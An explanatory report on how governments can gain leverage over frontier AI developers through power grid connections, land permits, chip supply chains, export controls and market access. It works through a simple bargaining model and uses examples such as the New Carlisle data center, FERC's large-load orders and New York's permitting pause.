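# Government leverage over frontier AI through energy, compute and market access

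## What frontier AI developers need from governments

Companies that build the most capable AI systems need electricity, specialized chips, customers and a legal home. Governments can grant, delay, attach conditions to or withdraw access to each, but this power is divided among many authorities. For a data center in Indiana, a county council decides on land use, a state commission rules on the utility's contracts, federal regulators oversee the interstate grid, and the government of Taiwan has authority over the factory that made the chips.

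A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the developers with the most computing capacity are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all American. The leading Chinese labs are also frontier developers, since they compete on capability with fewer chips.

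Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run their models. It comes from specialized chips in data centers. Because these chips differ in performance, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

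### Training a model, running it, and the power both take

Training is when a model learns patterns from data. In *What you need to know about AI energy use*, Ostrovsky (2026) estimates that a recent frontier training run takes around 10^26 calculations. If everyone on Earth did one calculation per second, that would take about 400 million years, so developers run hundreds of thousands of chips at once. Experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models use many times as much compute as the final run.

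Answering a request with a finished model, which the industry calls inference, takes roughly 10^14 calculations, a trillionth of the training run. But ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users by June 2026, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks, use far more computation than a free chatbot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. A developer that runs short of compute therefore has to choose between developing its next model and serving its paying customers.

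Both kinds of work happen in data centers, whose size the industry measures in electrical power. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a typical nuclear plant, and the city of San Diego draws around 800 MW on average. In March 2025 the leading AI system, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). By the end of November 2026, twenty months later, its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had reached 1,246 MW by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly four times as much. That figure covers only the computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment add 20 to 50 percent to a site's peak demand, although average consumption is usually 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

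Each generation of chips does more per watt, but larger models and growing demand have more than offset the savings. OpenAI's disclosures show that its fleet grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*, in Modern Power Systems, reports a forecast by Epoch AI and the research institute EPRI that training one leading model would require more than 4 GW by 2030. In July 2026, Ostrovsky put the figure at 10 GW if trends continue, while the largest American power plant can generate only about 7 GW. Developers could get around that limit by linking several sites with fiber-optic cable, but they would then have to satisfy more counties and utilities.

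### What the buildout costs and where it is

*The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, estimated in June 2026 that the biggest US technology companies would spend some $670 billion on computing clusters that year, about 2 percent of US GDP. Newer forecasts are higher. By late October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expected to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). The four spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). These totals cover all capital spending, so they overstate AI spending somewhat, though IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026) reports that most of the money goes to AI.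 Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion.

It is less clear how long this can last. The four companies and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated, as PYMNTS found in *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). In a Bank of America survey that November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one of the large spenders to announce a cut within six months.

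Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. With that much money in one site, avoiding delays matters more than getting cheap electricity. In the Carnegie model, a year's delay costs an American owner more than a doubling of the power price would.

The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5 percent, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues report. The American figure comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 count of known computing clusters, which put China second with 15 percent. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs and production records, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips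 that China makes itself. The two methods give similar figures for the United States but differ more on China, where smuggled chips make any figure uncertain.

Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than a single campus in New Carlisle, Indiana. A Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The American share seems unlikely to drop soon. *AI data center build advances at full speed* (Arnold, 2026) counted more than 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States.

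### Permissions from the chip factory to the customer

Amazon owns the New Carlisle campus, and Anthropic uses it for its Claude models.

The supply chain for AI chips starts outside the United States. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These chips also need high-bandwidth memory, and TSMC does the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which needs a license from the Dutch government to export its most advanced models. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments therefore have influence over every American developer's chip supply.

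The federal government can tax finished servers at the US border. In the Carnegie model, a 20 percent tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with 60 percent of it passed on to buyers, would cost a 100 MW American data center $172 million over its life, out of a total value of roughly $10 billion. Chips bound for China need an export license, unlike those that stay in Indiana. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) explains that under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reviews sales of chips up to the performance of Nvidia's H200 on a case-by-case basis.

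Developers also need land, and local governments decide whether they can build on it. In August 2024 St. Joseph County, Indiana, voted 7 to 2 to give final approval to Amazon's $11 billion data center project, Data Center Dynamics reported in *St. Joseph County leaders approve $11bn Amazon data center in Indiana*. The county also halved the company's property tax for ten years and granted a further exemption on its technology. Three county bodies had to approve the incentives, which a county official valued at about $1.9 billion in Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. One of the two officials who voted against the project objected that homeowners would be unlikely to get a similar tax cut. Data Center Dynamics' *Indiana council votes to turn agricultural land into data center campus* reports that county officials voted 8 to 1 to rezone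 almost 640 acres of farmland near Mishawaka for industrial use at another site. The developers still needed the city to extend its water and sewage systems before they could build there.

A site with wetlands may also need a federal permit. Gerber (2026), in *How 5 Indiana data centers avoided needing federal water permits*, traces how a Supreme Court ruling took the wetlands at five development sites out of federal jurisdiction, so Washington can no longer withhold a permit for building on them.

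The site also needs electricity. The local utility has to agree to supply it, and a state commission may have to approve the terms. In northern Indiana, the utility NIPSCO and its generating affiliate petitioned the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission (2026) to approve a special contract with a buyer named only as "Data Center Customer #1", the power purchase agreement behind that contract, and the depreciation rates for the new plant. A company that generates its own power on site needs less from the grid, but gas turbines emit nitrogen dioxide, so air-pollution regulators become involved.

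Once the chips are running, Anthropic can use them to train a model and serve it to users. It also needs market access, meaning legal permission to offer the model to consumers, businesses or agencies in a jurisdiction. Each country where it has customers can set its own terms. Government agencies are also buyers, and can choose another supplier.

### Which authority decides what

In the United States, several kinds of authority grant these permissions, and they differ in how they decide and how far their decisions reach. Departments under the president, such as Commerce, control exports for the whole country. The most important independent regulator here is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power and whose commissioners decide by vote. States regulate retail electricity sales, and counties and cities control land use.

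A dispute over data centers has been testing the limits of FERC's authority. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large loads, generally those above 20 MW, to the interstate transmission system. The secretary could propose the rules but not adopt them. The Washington Examiner noted in *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom* that FERC had never asserted jurisdiction over connecting retail customers, which has historically been a matter for the states.

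In June 2026 the commission acted more narrowly, ordering the six regional grid operators under its oversight to defend their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. It left retail service, siting and retail rates to the states. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), all six have now filed proposals, which differ on who pays for upgrades, when the operator may cut a large user's supply, and whether a project must supply its own power.

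In October 2026, FERC also rejected most of a plan from PJM, the grid operator for a region stretching from Chicago to the East Coast, to cut power first to new large users that had not arranged matching new generation. The commission found that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Commissioner David Rosner agreed that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers do, but he wanted state regulators to write that rule (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). Federal officials who offer a developer quick access to the grid, or threaten to block it, therefore usually share control over that access with others.

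When developers build abroad, they deal with the host government instead of a US county and state. Epoch AI's list of large sites includes two campuses in Malaysia, and OpenAI has a Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates. Such sites depend on two governments, because the host controls the land and electricity, while the US government can use its export rules to block the chips.

### Owners and renters

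The company that applies for these permissions is often not the one that trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, which own the data centers. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are part of companies that own enormous amounts of hardware. The table gives Epoch AI's data for the four largest known sites as of late November 2026.

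| Site | Computing power capacity | Owner | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Prometheus, Ohio | 676 MW | Meta | Meta |

The order of the largest AI data centers is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still ranked New Carlisle first earlier in November, and only about 80 percent of such capacity estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

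Which company a rule affects depends partly on who owns the data center. If St. Joseph County had refused the New Carlisle project, the refusal would have fallen on Amazon, which held the tax deal and the plans. Anthropic would have lost expected capacity, but could have looked for it elsewhere. A rule about what a model may do binds Anthropic directly, and affects Amazon only if Anthropic then needs less space. Meta both owns data centers and develops models, so both kinds of rule fall on it. An integrated company can, however, absorb some of a shortage. Google rents a large part of its compute to other firms or gives it to other internal uses, so it could in principle protect its AI lab by cutting those instead.

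When developers rent compute, governments can also reach them through the companies that own it. Epoch AI estimates that five companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute. A government with authority over one of them could order it to stop serving a particular customer. This would work even against a developer with no chips, land or offices in the country.

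## What leverage is and when a threat works

Leverage is the ability to change a company's conduct because the company would lose more by refusing than by complying. It depends on the government's legal powers, the company's alternatives and the size of the demand. A government that can cut off something a company needs may still lack leverage, because the company may have another source or may prefer going without to doing what officials ask.

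### When a company gives in

Let V be the company's value if it has the input in question, such as a grid connection or an export license. Let O be its value if the government withholds the input and the company has to use its outside option, the best alternative available to it, such as switching suppliers, building elsewhere, suing or shrinking its plans. Let C be the cost of complying with the demand, and let p be the company's estimate of the chance that the government would carry out its threat.

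A company that complies is left with V − C. One that refuses ends up with O with probability p and otherwise keeps V, so refusing is worth pO + (1 − p)V on average. Complying is the better choice when

C < p(V − O)

The right-hand side is the most that the government can get. The inequality simplifies a condition in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025), a survey of how states use economic strength to influence foreign governments and firms. The survey's version also covers evasion, which works like a low p because a buyer that can bring in banned goods through a third country has less to fear. The simplified version assumes that the company cares only about averages. A company that the loss would bankrupt might accept a larger demand.

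Suppose a state agency controls the grid connection for a planned data center. The project is worth $10 billion with the connection and $6 billion without it, because the company would have to use more expensive gas turbines on the site. The agency wants outside experts to test the company's models before release, which the company expects to cost it $1 billion. The company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the agency would really refuse the connection if it rejected the tests. Its expected loss from rejecting them is therefore $2 billion, which is more than the tests would cost, so it agrees to them.

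Now suppose a neighboring state offers a site with power, where the project would be worth $9 billion. Refusing the agency now puts only $1 billion at risk, with a 50 percent chance of losing it, so the company refuses. The agency's powers and the company's need for electricity have not changed.

### When a threat is credible

A threat is credible only if the government would gain more than it would lose by carrying it out. Suppose refusing a company's grid connection would be worth $300 million to the government, because it would free up capacity for other customers and make the next company take the government seriously, but would cost it $200 million in taxes and jobs. The government would come out ahead by refusing, so the company has reason to worry.

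But if the local utility has already built a power plant for this customer, refusing might cost the state $800 million. The company can see that refusing would hurt the agency itself, so it lowers its estimate of p to 10 percent. The agency can now demand at most $400 million, even though the company's outside option has not improved.

If both sides knew all the figures, p would be zero or one. It usually lies in between because the company does not know how much officials care about the issue, whether a court would stop them, or whether they will still be in office when the time comes to act.

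A threat also works only if complying makes the company less likely to lose the connection. Suppose the company sees a 30 percent chance, q, of losing it even after agreeing to the tests, perhaps because a later governor might cancel it. The condition then becomes C < (p − q)(V − O). The company would now accept at most $800 million in compliance costs, so it refuses the tests. An unpredictable government can therefore have little leverage over companies even when they fear it.

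| Situation | V | O | p | q | Most the agency can demand | Response to a $1 billion demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10bn | $6bn | 50% | 0% | $2bn | Complies |
| Good site in another state | $10bn | $9bn | 50% | 0% | $0.5bn | Refuses |
| Refusal would hurt the state more | $10bn | $6bn | 10% | 0% | $0.4bn | Refuses |
| Connection at risk even after complying | $10bn | $6bn | 50% | 30% | $0.8bn | Refuses |

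A government that deals with many companies may carry out a threat at a loss to protect its reputation. Clayton and colleagues point out that if it lets one target off, others will expect the same. But Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, a reply to their survey, argues that sanctions are credible only if the government can withstand pressure from people at home who are hurt by them.

### Denial, delay, conditions and selection

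A lever is a specific thing a government can grant or withhold, and governments can use one in four ways. The simplest is denial. The threat of denial works best when the government never has to carry it out, because a company that has received a final refusal has nothing left to protect and will turn to its outside option. Some denials involve no demand. A government that blocks a chip shipment to keep the chips from a rival's army has what it wants as soon as the shipment stops.

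Delay can do much of the same harm without a formal refusal. If each month of waiting costs the company in the example $100 million, an agency that keeps asking for more documents can impose a $1 billion loss in ten months. The agency can stop as soon as the company gives in, and the company may have no decision to challenge in court. Delay is a serious threat to AI developers because they lose more from waiting than from expensive electricity. It is also hard for outsiders to tell whether a delay is deliberate, because an understaffed office produces the same delays as a hostile one.

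With a conditional grant, the government approves a request on stated terms. The company knows what it has to do, which keeps q low. The government keeps its leverage after the grant only if it can withdraw what it gave. If it can, a company that has already built on the site may have more to lose.

A selective grant gives the input to some companies and not others. It is the form of leverage that picks winners by design, especially when there is too little power or too few chips for everyone. Denial and delay also pick winners if they fall on one company while its rivals go ahead, and they do that company more harm than if they fell on everyone. If every developer waits a year for electricity, their relative positions stay the same, but a developer that waits alone also loses customers to the others. A conditional grant on the same published terms for everyone lets each company decide whether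 to meet them, although some may find the terms much easier to meet.

### What does not count as leverage

A general rule sets the requirement and the penalty in advance for everyone. A company may still weigh complying against refusing, as it would with a threat, since a fine also makes refusal expensive. But officials lack discretion, the freedom to decide a case without published criteria that settle it. They cannot ask for something extra or excuse a company they like, so they have nothing to bargain with.

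A subsidy with no condition gives the government no leverage either. If the company in the example receives $1 billion that it can keep whatever it does, V and O both rise by $1 billion and the difference between them stays the same. The hope of another subsidy next year does give the government leverage if the company thinks its conduct will affect the decision.

A government can also control a company by owning it. If it nationalizes the company, it can appoint the directors and tell them what to do, even if the company would have been better off refusing. Clayton and colleagues describe a controlling stake in a foreign firm as a way to bypass the participation constraint, their name for the condition that the target must prefer complying. A nationalized AI developer would keep its chips and models, but it would still depend on researchers who could resign.

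A small stake does not give that control, and it can even weaken a threat. If the state in the example owned 10 percent of the project, refusing the connection would cost it $400 million as a shareholder on top of the $200 million in taxes and jobs. The total loss of $600 million is twice the $300 million it would gain.

Informal pressure from an official, such as a phone call or a critical speech, is leverage only if the company believes that something it needs depends on how it responds. Otherwise, the official is only trying to persuade the company.

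### Where the theory comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman developed the basic idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Nazi Germany's economic pressure on its neighbors in mind. Both countries benefit from trade, but one may be able to do without it much more easily than the other. Eichengreen (2026) summarizes Hirschman's "influence effect" as a dominant state arranging its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners more than itself. In the terms used above, the state makes V − O large for its partner while keeping its own cost of carrying out a threat low.

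Hirschman also devised a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is. Economists now call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index and use it mostly to measure concentration in markets. Concentration is only a rough guide to leverage, because even a single supplier has little power over a buyer that can easily do without the product.

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) moved the attention from pairs of countries to networks. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. A group of banks set it up in the 1970s to replace slow and insecure telegrams. Each new member made it more useful to the others, and by 2016 some 11,000 institutions depended on it. The banks had wanted an efficient system, but they had also created a hub that governments could use in two ways:

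- The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from a hub, or to penalize their use of it.
- The panopticon effect is the power to collect the information that passes through it. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else.

To use a hub for surveillance or exclusion, a state needs jurisdiction over it and suitable laws and agencies. In Farrell and Newman's account, the United States and its allies together met these conditions for SWIFT and could use it for both purposes. Much of the internet's traffic also passed through American companies, and the United States collected a great deal of information from them, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off.

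Farrell and Newman distinguish panopticon and chokepoint effects from market power, which comes from having many consumers, and from ordinary dependence on one country's goods. Governments' leverage over AI developers includes all of these. TSMC's factories are a chokepoint for advanced chips, and cloud companies could serve as panopticons because they know who rents large numbers of chips. The European Union's influence over American developers comes largely from the size of its market. A developer may depend on a county for a good site, but it can escape that local dependence by finding another county.

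Clayton and colleagues turned these ideas into mathematics. They define power as the difference between the target's value with and without the punishment, before it has made any concession. This is V − O. For a small country that loses access to some of its imported inputs, they derive the loss as

β / (σ − 1) × log(1 / (1 − Ω))

Here Ω is the share of spending that goes to the threatened inputs, and σ measures how easily producers can replace them. β, a number below one, measures how strongly output responds when all inputs increase together. The formula gives the fall in the logarithm of output. If the threatened inputs make up 10 percent of spending and β is 0.9, losing them reduces output by about 2 percent when they are easy to replace (σ = 5) and by about 61 percent when they are hard to replace (σ = 1.1). If σ is 1 or less, losing them stops production.

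An input can be a minor expense and still give a government a lot of leverage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion about the materials and equipment used to make AI chips. Many make up so little of the final cost that a price increase would hardly matter, and the danger is losing the supply altogether.

*A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), by the same three economists, presents a fuller model in which a powerful state links a firm's relationships with several suppliers. A firm that cheats one supplier can lose access to all of them. Such joint threats can make the firm better off at first, because suppliers trust it with deals they would otherwise consider too risky. The state then demands concessions, which use up some of that benefit.

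Both lines of work predict that leverage weakens with use. Farrell and Newman expect states that suffer or fear this pressure to build alternatives to the networks, and they cite China's effort to make its own chips after the United States moved against the telecoms firm ZTE. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, firms that expect an export ban start making the goods themselves, even inefficiently, which raises O. Promised rewards give firms less reason to do this, because a firm that turns one down is no worse off than before.

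### From states to companies

These theories mostly concern states that want something from foreigners. The inequality also applies easily to companies, and Clayton and colleagues explicitly allow the target to be a firm. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines its subject broadly enough to cover any actor that exploits its position in a network, so a cloud company could in principle use a chokepoint too.

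The theory starts from the fact that a state cannot simply give orders to foreigners. It can give orders to companies on its own territory if a law allows it, so leverage at home is most useful when officials want something that no statute requires or do not want to wait for a legislature. Unlike a foreign government, a domestic company can seek protection in court, and a good chance of winning there lowers p. The government also bears more of the damage, because the lost jobs and taxes are its own.

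Joint threats are harder for a government to organize at home than the models suggest, because separate authorities control land, electricity and exports, and a president can coordinate only some of them. But a single lever may be enough. Chips are useless without electricity, so a developer that loses power at a site gains little from keeping its chip supply. Joint threats are also less valuable for enforcing contracts where courts already do so.

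Bargaining with companies one at a time gives a government an advantage. Clayton and colleagues note that a small firm deciding whether to concede weighs only its own costs, not the effects on everyone else. An AI developer that accepts a new condition may similarly make it harder for its rivals to refuse. But there are so few frontier developers that they may anticipate this and resist together.

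### Two hard cases

Suppose a state requires a $500 million deposit, returned after four years, from everyone who wants to connect a large data center. An established company borrows the money at 5 percent, pays $100 million in interest and gets its connection. A start-up that cannot find a lender cannot connect.

The rule makes the established company pay a deposit, but gives officials no way to ask it for anything else. The start-up can't afford the deposit, so the rule doesn't change its conduct as intended and in effect denies it a connection. This favors the richer company, even though no official chose between them. If the agency can waive the deposit, it has a great deal of leverage over the start-up, because a company with no other way to connect might agree to almost anything in exchange.

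The other hard case is a company that complies although nobody has threatened it. Every developer might believe that the government punishes companies that criticize it, and so stay quiet, even if no official has ever mentioned a license or a permit. The inequality still applies, because p is the company's own estimate, which it can form without hearing a threat. Clayton and colleagues observe that a target may guess what a powerful state wants and do it, so an outsider sees neither a demand nor a threat. Officials might even get this compliance without wanting it.

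The risk has to depend at least partly on the company's conduct, though. A developer that installs its own gas turbines because permits are slow for everyone is protecting itself against general uncertainty. In the notation above, p and q are equal, and no concession would help. If a developer drops a lawsuit because it fears for its own permit, it thinks p is higher than q, and the government has leverage over it.

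It is difficult for outsiders to prove that a threat kept a company quiet, since companies have many other reasons to stay quiet. One test is whether developers that depend heavily on government decisions behave differently from those that do not, and whether the difference shrinks when officials lose control over those decisions. The number of threats a government carries out is a poor measure of its leverage, because a threat that works perfectly never has to be carried out.

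## Electricity, land and permission to connect

A data center earns nothing until it has power, so the government decision that matters most to a developer is usually the one that sets the connection date. The time from a data center's approval until its chips are running is called time to power. Much of it is spent on interconnection, the process of studying, approving and building a link between a large electricity user and the grid.

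### A year's delay against a doubled power bill

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled a 100 MW data center in ten countries over a twelve-year life to compare the cost of waiting with other costs. In their model, the United States site is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value different setbacks would destroy.

| Setback | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
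| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Electricity price rises by half | $221 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Gas turbine price doubles (sites with their own power) | $168 million |
| Natural gas price doubles (sites with their own power) | $20 million |

The usual state tax incentives are worth about as much to a company as opening six months sooner, so a state that offers them has no advantage over a neighbor that offers none but lets the company open six months earlier.

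In the model, electricity costs less than 5 percent of the site's annual revenue, so even doubling the power bill would cost less than a one-year delay. Chips and other computing equipment, the largest expense, cost about the same everywhere.

A delay is expensive mainly because it postpones revenue. A new 100 MW site running at full capacity takes in nearly $200 million a month. If the site opens late, the owner still gets that money, but it is worth less by then. The model discounts future income at about 6 percent a year, so putting off $10 billion by a year costs roughly $570 million, close to the figure in the table.

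A company waiting for power also loses money on idle capital, since it may already have paid for construction or be paying interest on a loan. The chips usually arrive last, which limits the loss, but developers that commit to delivery dates long in advance could be left storing chips they have no power to run.

A frontier developer probably loses more than the table shows. The calculation values computing power at its rental price, so it leaves out the customers a developer loses when its next AI model is late.

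The order of these figures is more reliable than their exact values. Phillips-Robins and colleagues worked mostly from public data and had to guess how fast chip rental prices will fall. A 5 percent change in revenue changes the site's value by about 8.5 percent, so an error of just over 3 percent in the revenue forecast would affect the value as much as a year's delay. The model also counts money by whole years, which is why a one-year delay costs less than two six-month delays. If data centers become less profitable, the price of power will matter more.

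The study estimates that developers typically wait 22 months for power in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and land permits, and the Emirati figure does not account for the war with Iran. One more year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries.

Almost any authority whose approval a project needs can delay it, but speeding it up is harder. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and a faster permit does not shorten that wait. Officials in the United Arab Emirates can at least tell state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first, whereas an American governor usually has to deal with several utilities, a regional grid operator and landowners.

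### What a threat of delay can get

These figures fit into the condition for compliance, C < p(V − O). Suppose a state agency threatens to delay a 100 MW site's connection for a year unless the company accepts a demand, and the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance the agency would follow through. If the company has no other source of power, it stands to lose $543 million, so it would accept a demand that costs up to about $270 million.

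A company may be able to use behind-the-meter power, which is electricity generated at the data center itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US site with its own gas turbines can open 18 months after approval, compared with 30 months for one that waits for the grid. A company that can get turbines in time avoids this delay but has to pay for the equipment and fuel.

The table of setbacks gives a rough idea of that cost. Doubling the price of turbines adds $168 million, so one set must cost about that much, and the gas must cost about $20 million. The company therefore risks roughly $190 million by refusing, and the agency can demand only half that.

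| Threat | V − O | Most the agency can demand (p = 50%) | Response to a $150 million demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year delay, no other power | $543m | $272m | Complies |
| Doubled electricity price | $441m | $221m | Complies |
| Three-month delay, no other power | $178m | $89m | Refuses |
| One-year delay, company can buy turbines | About $190m | About $95m | Refuses |
| One-year delay, turbines already running | About $20m | About $10m | Refuses |

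Delay costs more at a larger site because most data center costs rise in proportion to computing capacity. A year's delay would cost a 1 GW campus around $5.4 billion. But many of the things a government might ask for, such as outside tests of a model, would cost the company about the same whatever the size of the campus. A 1 GW campus is also hard to run on turbines alone. Control over grid connections therefore gives a government the most leverage over the largest campuses, which frontier developers use.

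### What federal regulators can and cannot do

FERC has influence over how long developers wait, but little over any one developer. Its orders of June 18, 2026 to the six grid operators rest on section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it challenge rules that may no longer be fair. According to FERC, the orders cover five subjects:

- how operators study applications from large users
- who pays for upgrades to the grid
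- sites that share a location with a power plant or generate their own power
- service for users that can cut their consumption on request
- joint studies of new power plants and the large users near them

Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems. "I say this not as a threat, but as a statement of duty," he added (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

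The orders gave the operators 60 days, but most of the proposals came in mid-November. PJM, whose region includes Northern Virginia's data centers, wants to study power plants and large users together in a single 12-month process. It told FERC that the new process should be twice as fast as its current one, but it doesn't expect to take the first applications until late November 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

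Several grid operators would let a data center connect sooner if it agrees to use less power when the grid is short. In PJM, such a customer would have to show it can cut its use within five minutes. Holland & Knight explains that PJM would suspend the service for 120 days after a first failure and end it after a second. For a 100 MW site that takes in $200 million a month and has no other power, four months without service could cost more than a year's delay in connecting.

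Other proposals would require customers to contribute money or new power supply. The Southwest Power Pool would spread up to $25 million of each connection's upgrade costs across its region and charge the new customer the rest over as long as 40 years. In New England, customers that want guaranteed service would have to bring new supply.

These grants are conditional and their terms are published, so officials have little room to ask one developer for something extra. The grants also offer developers a lot. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could accommodate 110 GW of new data centers if those sites cut their demand just 1 percent of the time.

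FERC has been careful about how far its authority reaches. When the Energy Department asked it to write rules in October 2025, the department said that connecting large users to the transmission system "falls squarely within" FERC's jurisdiction. According to Akin Gump's *FERC Clears the Way for Co-Location*, FERC said in its later decision on data centers that share a site with a power plant in PJM that it did not need to settle the question.

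It took a similar position in October 2026, when it rejected most of PJM's plan for shortages but let PJM keep a registry of large users, according to Troutman Energy Report. PJM expects supplies to become tight from 2027, and the registry will help it know where those users are when that happens.

### A pledge to pay and an offer of federal land

Companies that join the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026 promise to protect other customers from price increases that large users cause. The pledge is voluntary, but the Energy Department cited it in an October 2026 filing at FERC, arguing that large users must pay for the power plants and other infrastructure they need.

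The grid operator PJM planned to buy 6.8 GW of new capacity to cover a shortfall. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had found that PJM might be charging customers for costs they had not caused. The Department of Energy could not order PJM to change the plan, so it filed a statement supporting FERC, apparently its first of that kind in at least five years (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*).

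A company that breaks the pledge faces no stated penalty. But if FERC writes the same principle into PJM's rules, data centers will have to pay whether or not they signed. Developers might accept that if paying gets them connected sooner.

The federal government can also offer land. In Executive Order 14318, signed in July 2025, President Trump told agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centers that need more than 100 MW of new power, and to make federal sites available. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million. Four cabinet secretaries, including those of energy and commerce, can designate other projects, and the order publishes no criteria for choosing them. The Energy Department picked four of its own sites to start with: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River.

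As landlord, the government can attach conditions to a lease that it could not impose on a private site. President Biden's January 2025 order required developers on federal land to match their consumption with clean power, but Trump's order revoked it. A developer that dislikes the terms can build on private land, as the owners of the four largest campuses did. A federal site also still needs a connection from the local utility, unless the developer generates its own power.

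### New York stops processing permits

On July 14, 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul used environmental permits rather than grid connections to do this, instructing the state's environmental department in Executive Order 62 to stop processing most incomplete applications from data centers of 50 MW or more. As of May, developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW to the state's grid, including more than 8 GW that joined the queue in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026).

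The pause does not stop projects that need only local permits or those whose state applications were complete by July 14, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). It also exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, research, education or medical care.

Hochul described the pause as lasting a year, but the order ties its end to a statewide environmental study and sets no deadline for the study. The only fixed dates are for a parallel review of grid connections, with a technical conference due by the end of December 2026 and a white paper by February 12, 2027. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine also say it is unclear whether a governor can suspend permits in this way, and whether developers that have already invested heavily have a right to continue.

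Developers do not yet know what they will have to offer to get their permits. National Law Review's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) reports that state agencies are considering a fund for grid improvements that applicants would pay into. Until the state publishes its terms, the moratorium delays projects without giving developers any conditions to meet, and no single company can end it by making concessions.

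New York's leverage also depends on what other states do. A developer can take its project to Ohio or Indiana, and none of the four largest campuses is in New York. But at least 15 other states are considering a pause or ban, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Each pause leaves developers with fewer places to go, which gives the other states more leverage.

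In May, Hochul was still ruling out a moratorium. Within two months she changed her mind, and she then campaigned on the moratorium. Voters supported it two to one in an August poll. A company estimating how likely a state is to carry out a threat therefore has to follow opinion polls as well as the governor's statements.

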